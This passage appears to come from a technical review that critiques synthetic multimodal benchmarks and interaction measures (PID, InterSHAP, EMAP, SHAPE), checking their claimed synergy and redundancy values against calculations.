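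The CVX total may be closer than it looks. Liang and colleagues also applied Williams and Beer's measure to the four pure datasets and got totals between 0.29 and 0.33. The total information does not depend on how a measure divides it, so these should match the CVX totals of 0.21 and 0.22, but they are about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large. One nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits, so the CVX values are probably in nats. Converted to bits, the CVX totals would be between 0.30 and 0.32. A difference in clustering could also explain the gap.

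The calculation also assumes that no model could do better than the best trained one. Suppose f acts on each latent separately, with outputs that average zero, and dropout then removes a tenth of them. A model that knew the rule would be right about 90% of the time, and the label would carry at least 0.53 bits. The observed 75% would then reflect poor training as well as noise. The formula for f is too vague to rule this out, so the "truth" row is better read as a transformation of model accuracy than as a property of the data.

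### Dividing the total among latents

For the mixed datasets, Liang and colleagues divide the total information according to which latents enter the label. In their example, a label with 0.6 bits depends half on common information and half on information unique to X1, so R = 0.3 and U1 = 0.3. Four of the six mixed rows fit a simple rule. Latents from zc count as redundancy, equal numbers from z1 and z2 together count as synergy, and any surplus from z1 or z2 counts as uniqueness. The next table applies this rule to all six rows.

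| Latents in the label | Number from z1, z2, zc | Assigned R, U1, U2, S | R, U1, U2, S by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1\*, z2\*, zc\* | 25, 25, 25 | 0.13, 0, 0, 0.27 | 0.13, 0, 0, 0.27 |
| z1, z2\*, zc\* | 50, 25, 25 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.13, 0, 0.25 |
| z1, z2, zc\* | 50, 50, 25 | 0.18, 0, 0, 0.36 | 0.11, 0, 0, 0.43 |
| z1\*, z2\*, zc | 25, 25, 50 | 0.22, 0, 0, 0.22 | 0.22, 0, 0, 0.22 |
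| z2\*, zc\* | 0, 25, 25 | 0.21, 0, 0.21, 0 | 0.21, 0, 0.21, 0 |
| z2\*, zc | 0, 25, 50 | 0.34, 0, 0.17, 0 | 0.34, 0, 0.17, 0 |

The clearest error is in the second row, where the assigned redundancy is zero even though half of zc enters the label and both modalities contain zc. Any information zc provides about the label is therefore redundant under BROJA. If all latents in the label contribute equally to a noisy sum and the best possible accuracy is 71%, which the best model achieved, zc alone provides about 0.04 bits, or 0.03 if the generator selects a new half for each example. Both figures are lower bounds on R, and both estimators report 0.04. The assigned values seem to include zc's share in U1.

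Even a consistent count would not measure information. The 25 latents in z2\* count as uniqueness when z1 is absent from the label and as synergy when z1\* is present, although they contribute to the average in the same way in both cases.

### Models trained on these datasets

Liang and colleagues also trained ten kinds of multimodal model and applied the PID estimators to their predictions. The average value for the intended kind of information was 0.41 on the redundancy dataset, 0.37 on the uniqueness datasets and 0.21 on the synergy dataset. They conclude that synergy is the hardest to capture. But average accuracy was 68% on both the synergy and uniqueness datasets, and the best models reached 74% on the synergy dataset, about as high as on the others. A low synergy value is not necessarily a failure of the model, since not all the information about the label in the synergy dataset is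 synergy.

Their two tables of results do not match. In the summary table, the additive model, which averages the outputs of two single-modality predictors, has 66% accuracy on the synergy dataset. In the detailed table, this model has 56%, and the 66% is listed for a model that also rewards agreement between the two predictors. The other results are switched in the same way, so at least one table has the wrong labels for several models.

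This matters for claims about which models can learn which kinds of information. In the detailed table, the additive model reaches only 61% on the dataset whose label depends on z1, while the best models reach 74%. An additive model could solve this task by ignoring X2, so its low score must come from training rather than from its structure.

Liang and colleagues also use the ten datasets to choose models for new data. Given a new dataset, they find the synthetic dataset with the most similar proportions of R, U1, U2 and S, and recommend the three models that did best on it. On six real datasets, the recommended models achieved between 95% and 100% of the best model's accuracy. This procedure uses estimated proportions for both the new and the synthetic datasets, so errors in the "truth" row do not affect it.

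### Counting features

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, replaced the normally distributed latents with random bits. Each modality contains a shared part and a private part:

X1 = [xr, xu1], X2 = [xr, xu2]

Masks select the bits used to compute the label. They always select eight, of which between zero and eight are private, divided as equally as possible between the modalities. In some versions, a neural network then transforms X2 to make it look less like X1. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained a separate encoder on each modality and measured how similar their representations were. As the number of private bits rose, the maximum similarity between the encoders' representations fell, and similarity became a worse predictor of accuracy.

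Liang and colleagues define redundancy as the number of selected shared bits and uniqueness as the number of selected private bits. This heuristic, as they call it, is a workable way to vary the data, but it does not give the amounts of information in the PID sense, which depend on the labelling rule. They describe that rule only as a nonlinear function. The first two rows below are their own small illustrations with two selected bits, and the last two apply parity to eight bits.

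| Labelling rule | Shared and private bits | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of one shared bit and one from X1 | 1, 1 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OR of one private bit from each modality | 0, 2 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parity of seven shared bits and one from X1 | 7, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity of six shared bits and one private bit from each modality | 6, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the OR gate on independent inputs. Its information is all unique by count, but none of it is unique under BROJA. In the third row, seven of the eight bits are shared, but X2 carries no information about the label because a parity is unpredictable until all its bits are known. In the fourth row, adding a private bit from X2 makes all the information about the label synergistic.

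Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, reused this generator with eight shared bits and four private bits per modality. They added a training objective that pushes the two encoders towards similar representations, and varied its strength. With six or eight shared bits in the label, stronger alignment improved each encoder's accuracy until the accuracy levelled off. They precisely controlled only the number of bits of each type, although they describe the generator as giving precise control over the composition of information.

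### Several labels for each example

Another way to separate the kinds of information is to give each example several labels. Tonekaboni, Schuster and Uhler (2026) did this in *MultiLoReFT* to test a method that splits representations into one shared and two private parts. Their first simulation draws two shared bits with a little noise, two private numbers for modality 1 from a Weibull distribution, and two for modality 2 from a beta distribution. For each modality, a random linear map turns the shared numbers and that modality's private numbers into a longer input vector.

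The shared label has four classes, one for each combination of the shared bits. Each private label also has four classes, which record whether each private number is above or below its median. None of the labels uses a threshold on a sum. By the PID equations, each label carries only one type of information. The shared label has almost exactly 2 bits of redundancy, because the noise is too small to hide the bits, and each private label has 2 bits of uniqueness.

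These labels can show whether a method has failed to fully separate shared from private information. Tonekaboni and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each part of the representation. The shared part predicted the shared label perfectly, but the private parts also predicted it with 82% and 62% accuracy, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Two competing methods separated the information less well, since both of their private parts predicted the shared label with at least 99% accuracy.

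In their second simulation, the latents depend on one another. The binary labels still isolate redundancy and uniqueness, but the continuous targets do not. One target, described as specific to modality 2, is the sum of a shared variable and private noise. At least three quarters of its variance comes from the shared variable, which modality 1 also contains.

The first simulation has a fourth, joint label. A random permutation sorts the 64 combinations of the shared label and the two private ones into at most eight classes. Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) reuse this simulation in *Latent Verse*, which presents a tool for analysing representations, and state that neither modality alone can predict the joint label. However, if each class contains eight combinations, one modality can partly predict it. Modality 1 reveals the shared label and its own private label, which leaves four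 equally likely combinations. The best guess is therefore right at least 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Often two or more of the four belong to the same class, which raises the accuracy further. Averaged over all permutations, the best possible classifier using one modality would be right about 40% of the time and would have 1.3 of the label's 3 bits of information.

Tonekaboni and colleagues use the joint label to test whether representations from both modalities work well together. Their method scored 40.3%, the highest of the methods they compared, and simply joining the original representations scored 32.7%. A model that read both modalities perfectly would score 100%. A model could reach about 40% using only one modality, so none of these scores shows that a model combined the two.

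## Why a thresholded sum does not isolate synergy

In the synergy dataset of Liang and colleagues, the label depends on the two private vectors, z1 and z2, a combination they describe as complete synergy. But the rule adds functions of the latents and compares the sum with a threshold, so someone who knows one large term can often guess which side of the threshold the sum falls on. A simplified version of the rule makes it possible to calculate how much of the information is synergy.

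Suppose that the function f acts on each latent separately and that both labels are equally common. The sum then splits into a part that depends only on z1 and a part that depends only on z2. Each part adds up 50 independent terms, so it is close to normally distributed. Let A and B be these two parts, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without noise, the rule is

Y = 1 if A + B > 0, and otherwise Y = 0

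A contains all the information in X1 that is relevant to the label, and B contains all the relevant information in X2. Unless a source is named, the numbers below were calculated for this report from this rule and the definition of PID.

### What one term reveals

Someone who knows that A = a has to predict whether B is greater than −a. The probability of this is Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Since A is itself standard normal, Φ(A) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averages over examples therefore become integrals over a probability p. The best guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so

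accuracy from A alone = ∫ max(p, 1 − p) dp = 0.75

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The same substitution gives the average uncertainty that remains once A is known:

H(Y|A) = ∫ h(p) dp = 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721 bits

I(A;Y) = 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits

B also carries 0.279 bits about the label, and A and B together determine it, so the total is 1 bit. By the PID equations, R + U1 = R + U2 = 0.279 bits. In a purely synergistic dataset, R, U1 and U2 would all be zero. The dataset is therefore not purely synergistic under any definition that satisfies the equations, including those that allow negative parts.

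How the bit divides does depend on the definition. If no part is negative, synergy lies between 0.443 and 0.721 bits. BROJA gives the upper end of this range. As with the AND gate, the two inputs have identical relationships to the label, so the matching that sets B equal to A in every example leaves no uniqueness, and

R = 0.279, U1 = U2 = 0, S = 0.721

Since A and B are independent, this redundancy is what Harder and colleagues call mechanistic.

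In a closely related experiment, Liang and colleagues drew points from two normal clusters centred at μ and −μ and treated the two coordinates of each point as modalities. In one version, they labelled the points with the best linear classifier. When the line through the centres is at 45 degrees to the axes, this classifier adds the coordinates and checks the sign. Redundancy and synergy both peaked at this angle. The corresponding q found by their CVX estimator lay along the diagonal, where the coordinates are equal, and they hypothesised that this would hold exactly for continuous data. It does, by the argument above, because at 45 degrees both coordinates have the same relationship to the label.

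They also described the same points by their distance from the origin and their angle. The angle alone determines which side of the line a point is on, so almost all the information became unique to the angle, although the total amount did not change. So whether a thresholded sum contains synergy depends on which quantities the designer treats as modalities.

### Noise and unequal weights

The labels in the original generator are noisy. A simple way to represent this is to add an independent normal variable N to A + B before applying the threshold. The designer can also give one term more weight than the other. The table shows three cases, with information in bits.

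| Label is 1 when | Best accuracy, both | A alone | B alone | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B > 0 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| A + B + N > 0, with N as variable as A + B | 75% | 67% | 67% | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2A + B > 0 | 100% | 85% | 65% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.46 |

Noise reduces synergy much more than redundancy, and with enough noise the two become nearly equal. When the noise N is much larger than A + B, the probability of label 1 is close to ½ plus a small multiple of A + B. The information about the label is proportional to the average square of this deviation from ½. Because A and B are independent, their average squares add, so the two terms together carry twice as much information as either one. Redundancy equals the information in one term, which leaves the same amount for synergy. For example, if N has nine times the variance of A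 + B, R is 0.023 bits and S is 0.024 bits.

Unequal weights create uniqueness. In the last row, halving A and adding suitable independent noise produces a variable with exactly the same relationship to the label as B. All of B's own information about the label is therefore redundant with A's, so U2 is zero, and the rest of A's information is unique to A. Varying the weights to adjust "the amount of synergy" also changes uniqueness and redundancy.

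### Comparison with the published estimates

The best model of Liang and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on the synergy dataset, so the second row applies. It predicts R = 0.13 and S = 0.15. BATCH, their neural estimator, gave R = 0.11 and S = 0.15, with 0.02 bits of uniqueness for each modality. These estimates are close to the predictions, even though the noise level was chosen only to match the accuracy. By contrast, the paper's reference values are R = 0 and S = 0.56.

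CVX gave R = 0.07 and S = 0.14. These values are probably in nats (about 0.10 and 0.20 bits), as the ratio of totals in the previous section suggested. The cluster experiment supports this, since Liang and colleagues report a total of 0.65 nats for a label that carries ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The excess synergy may be the clustering artefact described earlier. Subtracting the artefact's 0.05 from S leaves 0.09, which is 1.3 times R, compared with the ratio of 1.2 that the noisy sum predicts.

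Both estimators therefore seem to have detected real redundancy in the data. A reader who trusted the reference values would count that redundancy as estimation error.

### Synergy without interaction

Attribution methods explain a model's output, which may be a raw score or a probability. For the rule above, the natural score is A + B. If masking replaces a missing term with its average, zero, then the Shapley values at A = a and B = b are a and b, and the interaction is (a + b) − a − b + 0 = 0, as it is for any additive score with a fixed baseline. A correct method applied to this score therefore reports no interaction for any example. A benchmark that labels the data "synergy" and requires a large interaction would mark this answer wrong and give credit to a method that reported an interaction where there is none.

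The sum has synergy even without the threshold. Suppose the target is T = A + B + N, where N again has the same variance as A + B. A or B alone then carries ½·log2(4/3) = 0.208 bits about T, and together they carry 0.5 bits. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, proved that when each input forms a joint normal distribution with the target, some jointly normal q attains the minimum in the BROJA definition. Here that q again has A = B, which gives R = 0.208 and S = 0.292. An ordinary linear regression problem can therefore contain more synergy than redundancy, so positive BROJA synergy does not imply that the best predictor has a joint term.

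Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, distinguish two ways a second modality can improve predictions: complementarity, where a model adds up independent signals, and synergy, where it needs both signals at once. In their terms, A + B > 0 is complementarity. Across four models that predicted the survival of brain-tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity, they found that interactions accounted for only 3 to 5% of the measured contributions. The share was 3.7% even in a model that multiplied the two modalities' representations together.

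The same ambiguity affects methods for learning synergy. *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) trains a linear map to predict a model's joint representation from its single-modality representations, and uses the unpredicted remainder as a training signal for synergy. Its theoretical argument assumes the linear prediction carries at most R + U1 + U2 bits about the label. A thresholded sum violates this assumption when the single-modality representations are A and B and the joint one is A + B. The linear prediction is then exact, so the remainder is zero and the prediction carries the full bit about the label, compared with R + U1 + U2 = 0.279 bits. *SynCo* treats the assumption as a hypothesis and tests it on data with a different kind of label.

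### Interactions created by the output scale

The result changes if a method explains the label, or its probability, instead of the score. Let the output be 1 when a + b > 0 and 0 otherwise, and let masking replace a missing term with random draws from its normal distribution. Then v(1) = Φ(a), v(2) = Φ(b) and v(none) = ½, so

interaction = v(1,2) − Φ(a) − Φ(b) + ½

| A | B | v(1,2) | v(1) | v(2) | Interaction |
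|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | −0.18 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.159 | +0.36 |

In the first row, each term alone makes label 1 likely, so their effects overlap and the interaction is negative. In the second row, B alone makes label 1 unlikely, but the label is 1 anyway, so the interaction is positive. The interaction averages zero over all examples. At the boundary where a + b = 0, the interaction jumps from −½ to +½ as the label changes. These values correctly describe the thresholded output, but they come from the threshold alone, and they cannot match an answer key with one fixed positive amount of synergy.

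Noise makes these interactions smaller. If the labels follow the second row of the earlier table and the model outputs their true probabilities, the interaction is −0.01 at A = B = 1 and +0.10 at A = 2, B = −1. So two models with the same additive score can have different interactions because one makes more confident predictions.

Swift and colleagues avoided a similar problem. Their survival models produce a score whose exponential is the patient's relative risk. If the score is a + b and zero is the baseline, the interaction on the risk scale is

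e^(a+b) − e^a − e^b + 1 = (e^a − 1)(e^b − 1)

which is non-zero whenever both terms are. They therefore measured interactions on the score itself. As a check, they applied their method to a linear combination of two independent risk scores and obtained an interaction below 10^−15. The masking method also mattered. For one model, the interaction share was 3.0% when average values replaced the missing modality and 3.5% when values from other patients did, but 12.1% when zeros did.

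Wenderoth and colleagues rebuilt the generator from Liang's group with a plain sum as the label and called the results the SUM datasets. On the synergy version, interactions accounted for 15.1% of a trained network's behaviour by their measure, InterSHAP, compared with 98% for a network trained on XOR data. They attribute the low value to the data, in which one modality's sum can determine the label or nearly determine it.

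The low value is roughly what an additive score would produce. InterSHAP uses the probability of the predicted class, averages its interaction over examples, and divides by the sum of all averaged effects. For the exact rule A + B > 0, this probability averages ½ with neither term, ⅔ with one, and 1 with both. The interaction is 1 − ⅔ − ⅔ + ½ = ⅙ and the total change is ½, so InterSHAP should be 33%. A less confident model would give a lower value. Wenderoth and colleagues report an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 87.6% with both modalities. For a well-calibrated model with an additive score and 87.6% accuracy, the same calculation gives about 19%.

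The comparison is approximate because it is unclear which datasets their averages cover. They report an average F1 score of 79% with a single modality. If the two terms are independent and normal and the labels are equally common, accuracy averaged over the two modalities cannot exceed 75%, whatever the weights. The 79% may therefore include SUM datasets in which one modality determines the label, or the two labels may not be equally common.

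### The additive model's low accuracy

If the score is a function of X1 plus a function of X2, an additive model can represent the rule exactly and should match any other model. Liang and colleagues' results appear to contradict this. In their summary table, the additive model reached 66% on the synergy dataset, while tensor fusion, which multiplies the modalities' representations together, reached 74%. They conclude that additive models do not capture synergy well.

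One possible explanation is that f mixes z1 and z2. The additivity argument requires each output of f to depend on latents from only one modality. If f were a neural network applied to the joined vector, one output could depend on latents from both, and the sum would contain joint terms. The paper describes f too vaguely to settle the question, and the documentation for Liang and colleagues' code names the script that generates the data but does not define f.

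Mixing alone would not necessarily explain a gap of eight points. Suppose f forms random linear combinations of all the latents, each with standard deviation 1, and applies the S-shaped function tanh to each. A weighted sum of the latents then still accounts for about 93% of the variance in the average. With enough noise to limit the best model to 75%, an additive model would reach about 74%. A stronger kind of mixing could widen the gap. If f multiplied latents from z1 by latents from z2, for example, there might be no additive part left. But each modality alone would then carry little information about the label, whereas BATCH estimated 0.13 bits for each, almost exactly the amount expected from the noisy sum.

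Poor training is a more likely explanation, as it was for the additive model's low accuracy on the uniqueness datasets. The additive model's 66% on the synergy dataset is about what a model using only A or only B should achieve. The summary table gives 56% for early fusion, a network that receives both modalities together and can represent interactions, although the detailed table gives this figure for the additive model. Whichever table is correct, some models performed well below what their structure allows, so the gap between 66% and 74% is weak evidence that the task needs interactions. Inspecting f in the code or training a better additive model would show whether it does.

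### What sum-based labels can test

Summing and thresholding are not a problem when all the latents in the label come from the same source. The redundancy and uniqueness datasets described earlier therefore isolate the intended kind of information for any function f, with or without noise.

Sums are also useful for testing graded importance. With the score w1·A + w2·B, the designer can choose the weights and knows how much each modality contributes to each example's score. But the answer key must specify which measure of importance it uses, because an attribution method might agree with one measure and not the others. With weights 2 and 1, for example, typical contributions to the score are in the ratio 2 to 1, shares of its variance are in the ratio 4 to 1, and A alone gives 85% accuracy while B alone gives 65%.

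Although this dataset is not an example of pure synergy, it can serve as a negative control for interactions. On the score scale, the correct interaction is exactly zero for every example, as in the check by Swift and colleagues. If a method finds an interaction on that scale, the method introduced it, perhaps through masking.

### Two checks for any generator

Designers can test a supposed synergy dataset by first training a model on each modality alone and measuring its accuracy. If the two labels are equally common and the best possible accuracy from one modality is 50%, that modality carries no information about the label. If this holds for both modalities, R, U1 and U2 are zero under any definition with non-negative parts, and all the information about the label is synergy.

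The second check is the accuracy of an additive model, which shows whether the task requires interactions. For both checks, the table gives the best accuracy that each kind of model can reach on exact rules.

| Rule | One modality | Additive model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| AND of two bits | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| A + B > 0 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

AND shows why the first check needs equally common labels. Three quarters of its labels are 0, so always guessing 0 is right 75% of the time, and seeing one input does not improve this accuracy. Yet each input carries 0.311 bits of information about the label. When the labels are unbalanced, a better test is whether seeing a modality improves the predicted probabilities.

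The XOR row shows that an additive model can beat chance even on pure synergy. One that predicts 1 whenever X1 + X2 is positive computes OR and gets three of the four cases right. An additive model trained in the usual way, to predict probabilities, would instead predict ½ in every case. The important comparison is therefore between the best additive model and the best joint model, both adequately trained. If they perform equally well, the dataset cannot show whether an attribution method detects necessary interactions.

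Yarici and AlRegib report a version of both checks on Trifeature, a benchmark of artificial images. In its synergy task, the label depends on whether the texture in one image and the colour in another form one of a chosen set of pairs. They froze a trained model and fitted linear classifiers to its representations. The classifiers scored 50.00% on each modality alone, 50.00% on both representations side by side, and 77.58% on the joint representation. A linear classifier on the two representations side by side is an additive model, so these results are what a dataset of pure synergy should produce. They are not conclusive, because a more flexible additive model might do better. However, Yarici and AlRegib also report that texture and colour can each be recovered from the corresponding representation, so the classifiers are unlikely to have failed for lack of information.

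The more recent *SynIB* (Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues, 2026), which Liang co-authored, uses labels that pass both checks. It tests a training method on XOR tasks, where the amount of synergy follows from the rule. Standard training failed to recover the synergy. The new method recovered it by penalising the model for remaining confident when one modality was masked.

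## High-dimensional XOR data and the InterSHAP test

XOR is a reliable rule for building a synergy dataset, but two bits bear little resemblance to medical records or images. Wenderoth and colleagues therefore spread each bit over many noisy numbers. They used the resulting high-dimensional XOR (HD-XOR) datasets to test InterSHAP, their measure of how much of a model's behaviour comes from interactions between modalities.

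### Hiding the bits

The generator draws two fair bits, i1 and i2, and sets the label to their XOR. It then replaces each bit with a vector of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean −0.35 if the bit is 0 or 0.35 if it is 1. A single number identifies the bit only 64% of the time, but the sum of many identifies it almost perfectly. The four datasets differ in where the generator puts the two vectors.

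| Dataset | X1 contains | X2 contains | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | both vectors | noise | unique to X1 |
| Synergy | the vector for i1 | the vector for i2 | synergistic |
| Redundancy | both vectors | the same two vectors | almost all redundant |
| Random | noise | noise | none, because the label is random |

Finally, the generator scales the vectors to unit length and multiplies them by a random matrix that differs between modalities. The two copies of the same vector in the redundancy dataset therefore look different. With two modalities, X1 has 110 numbers and X2 has 90. Each dataset has 20,000 examples, 70% of them for training.

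The uniqueness dataset is a better control than the gate Y = X1. Its label is still an XOR, so a model has to combine features to predict it, but those features are all in one modality, X1. A measure of interactions between modalities should be zero here, even though the model depends heavily on interactions within X1.

Wenderoth and colleagues also trained networks on each modality alone, the first of the two checks described in the previous section. They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the labels and is close to accuracy when the labels are balanced and the errors are evenly spread. On the synergy dataset, the single-modality networks scored 50.3% and 51.8%, about what guessing would give. On the redundancy dataset, they scored 96.7% and 91.4%, so either modality alone was nearly enough to predict the label.

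A network with both modalities scored 99.5% on the uniqueness dataset but only 92.4% on the synergy dataset. The network learned the rule less well when the bits were in different modalities. Noise in the vectors is unlikely to explain the difference, because a score of 99.5% requires a vector length d of at least about 64, and the synergy task can be solved equally well at that length.

### From Shapley values to a percentage

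As described earlier, a modality's Shapley value includes half of its interaction with the other modality. InterSHAP separates the two. For M modalities, it first calculates an interaction for each pair i and j:

φij = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 · (M − 1)!) ] · [ v(S,i,j) − v(S,i) − v(S,j) + v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of the other modalities, |S| is the number of modalities in the set, and v is the model's output when only the listed modalities are present. The second bracket is the familiar interaction formula with the modalities in S added to every term. This is the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in game theory in 1999. The separate contribution of modality i is what remains of its Shapley value after subtracting its interactions:

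φii = φi − Σ over j ≠ i of φij

With two modalities, these formulas become much simpler:

φ12 = φ21 = ½ · [v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)]

φ11 = v(1) − v(none), φ22 = v(2) − v(none)

The four terms add up to v(1,2) − v(none), the total change in the output. The global InterSHAP score averages each term over the dataset, takes absolute values, and divides the interactions by the total:

InterSHAP = Σ over i ≠ j of |average φij| / Σ over all i, j of |average φij|

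The local score is the same fraction computed for a single example, using that example's φij instead of the averages. Wenderoth and colleagues also average the local scores over a dataset to compare them with the global score.

InterSHAP masks a modality by replacing it with values from other training examples and averaging the results over several draws. The output v is the probability of the model's predicted class, so the method doesn't require labels. With M modalities, each example requires 2^M combinations, so the amount of computation grows quickly with M but not with the number of features in each modality.

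For exact XOR, the output is 1 when the model is given both bits and ½ otherwise. Neither bit contributes on its own, so the InterSHAP score is 100%. The score measures a share of the change in the output, which can differ from the share of information that is synergistic. For the AND gate, the formula gives 33%, while BROJA classes 62% of the information as synergy.

### Results with two modalities

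Wenderoth and colleagues first applied InterSHAP to the oracle function, which tests the measure without errors from training. They then applied it to a trained three-layer network that receives both modalities together. The table includes three other measures, explained below.

| Measure | Uniqueness, oracle | Uniqueness, network | Synergy, oracle | Synergy, network | Redundancy, network | Random, network |
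|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP, global (%) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 38.6 | 57.8 |
| InterSHAP, local average (%) | 1.8 | 3.4 | 96.9 | 85.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| EMAP gap (F1 points) | 0 | 0 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| SHAPE (F1 points) | 1.6 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |
| PID synergy estimate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

For the oracle, the global score is almost exactly right, but the local average is slightly too high on uniqueness and slightly too low on synergy. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to masking. With a limited number of draws, v(1) is rarely exactly ½ for a given example. These errors average out in the global score, but the local score takes absolute values before averaging, so it counts them as real effects.

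The trained network's global scores are also close to 0 and 100%. Here the scores match how the network must work, because it could not reach 92.4% on the synergy dataset without combining the modalities.

A comparison of network designs supports this. A network that joined the modalities at an intermediate layer had a lower F1 score on the synergy dataset, 80.0%, but its InterSHAP was still 94.8%. This is reasonable because InterSHAP ignores correctness, and a network can depend on the combination of inputs and still predict the wrong class. A network that joined the modalities just before its output layer had an F1 score of 49.7% and an InterSHAP of 0.5%. If the output layer only adds up what it receives, this network's score is additive and cannot represent XOR. Training also seems to have gone badly, since the same design reached an F1 score of only 60.5% on the uniqueness dataset, where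 one modality is enough.

### Where the right score is unknown

Wenderoth and colleagues predicted scores near 0% for uniqueness and near 100% for synergy, but they consider the correct score on redundant and random data unclear. On the redundancy dataset, a network could predict every label correctly by reading both bits from one modality, which would score 0%, or one bit from each, which would score 100%. The reported 38.6% may accurately describe the trained network, but there was no oracle to compare it with.

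On random data, the network's F1 score was 50.0%, but it gave the class it predicted an average probability of 79.8%. It had trained for 200 epochs on 14,000 examples with meaningless labels, so it had probably memorised many of them. Its outputs on new examples still varied with both modalities, and InterSHAP attributed 57.8% of this variation to interactions.

Wenderoth and colleagues present this as a strength because the measure can describe a model that performs badly. But it also means that a high score is not evidence of useful synergy. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, a 2026 paper on learning from unlabelled data, treats InterSHAP results over 15 random seeds as strong evidence that its training objective encourages the modalities to complement each other. Memorising noise could also raise the score, so supporting that conclusion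 requires a gain in accuracy too. *MSCR* (2026), which presents another training method, pairs InterSHAP with a more direct test that checks whether the joint model is right on examples where the single-modality predictors are wrong.

### The same interaction in EMAP

EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive function projection, measures how much accuracy a model loses when its predictions are replaced by the closest additive approximation. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced it for models that read images and text. The approximation for an example is

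additive version = (average output with x1 fixed) + (average output with x2 fixed) − (overall average output)

To calculate these averages, they run the model on every pairing of an X1 with an X2 from the evaluation set, including pairs that never occurred together. They prove that no additive function approximates the model with lower squared error over all these pairs.

If masking uses values from other examples, the three averages are v(1), v(2) and v(none). The model's output minus its additive version is then exactly the interaction from which InterSHAP starts. The two measures ask different questions about it. InterSHAP compares its size with the separate contributions, while EMAP tests whether removing it changes the model's performance. (Hessel and Lee apply EMAP to the model's scores before they become probabilities, so the numbers can still differ.)

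On artificial data that require interactions, removing interactions lowered a network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images that was designed to require both modalities, a large pretrained model fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. On seven other tasks with images and text, removing interactions often reduced performance little or not at all, even when the complex model had outperformed a simpler one. A better score from a more expressive model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses interactions.

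On HD-XOR, the EMAP gap is the difference in F1 between the network and its additive version. The synergy network's F1 fell by 43.5 points to about 49%, the level of guessing. The redundancy network's F1 fell by only 1.8 points, although InterSHAP attributed 38.6% of its behaviour to interactions. The interactions changed its probabilities considerably but rarely its predicted label.

### How the choice of metric affects SHAPE

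In SHAPE, Hu and colleagues apply the interaction formula to accuracy on a whole dataset. Wenderoth and colleagues used macro F1 instead, which changes the correct answer. For exact XOR, setting one bit to zero leaves predictions that are right half of the time, and masking both leaves a constant guess. With accuracy, SHAPE is

1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0.5

A constant guess on balanced labels has a macro F1 score of only ⅓, because the F1 score for the label it never predicts is zero. With macro F1, the result is therefore

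1 − ½ − ½ + ⅓ = 0.333

This agrees with the reported 33.1 points. A reader who expected 100, or even 50, would conclude that the measure failed on the oracle.

The same effect can explain the 15.1 points on random data. With both modalities, the network guesses at random and has an F1 score of ½. If setting either modality to zero makes the network always predict the same label, SHAPE is ½ − ⅓ − ⅓ + ⅓, or 16.7 points. If accuracy were used instead of F1, all four terms would be ½ and SHAPE would be zero.

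Wenderoth and colleagues note that SHAPE's −47.1 on the redundancy dataset does not fit the other measures, and attribute this to masking and the choice of baseline. However, SHAPE should be negative when either modality is nearly sufficient on its own. The formula implies that the network's F1 score averaged 89% with one modality set to zero, so the second modality added little to the first.

InterSHAP gave a positive interaction for the same network. In the published breakdown, X1 adds 0.27 to the probability, X2 adds 0.03 and their interaction adds 0.19. The difference may come from masking. Replacing a modality with zeros removes its evidence, but replacing it with values from another example often adds evidence for the wrong label, which makes the remaining modality seem much less sufficient.

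### A synergy estimate that is highest on random data

The last row of the results table gives CVX's estimate of PID synergy, which was 0.39 on the synergy dataset but 0.48 on random data. If the estimate is for the true labels, the correct value for random data is zero, because the inputs contain no information about those labels.

Wenderoth and colleagues interpret the high value on random data as a sign that the network had learned synergistic relationships. This is possible if the estimate measures synergy in the network's predictions instead of the true labels, since predictions can depend on both modalities even when the labels do not. But a prediction with two possible values cannot contain more than 1 bit of synergy, and XOR already has about that much. The correct value on random data therefore cannot be noticeably higher than on the synergy dataset, so the ranking must be due to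 estimation error.

The clustering step in CVX is a likely cause. With too many clusters for the number of examples, each pairing of an X1 cluster and an X2 cluster contains only a few examples. The pairing then appears to determine the prediction even when neither cluster does alone, which looks just like synergy.

### Interactions that cancel in the average

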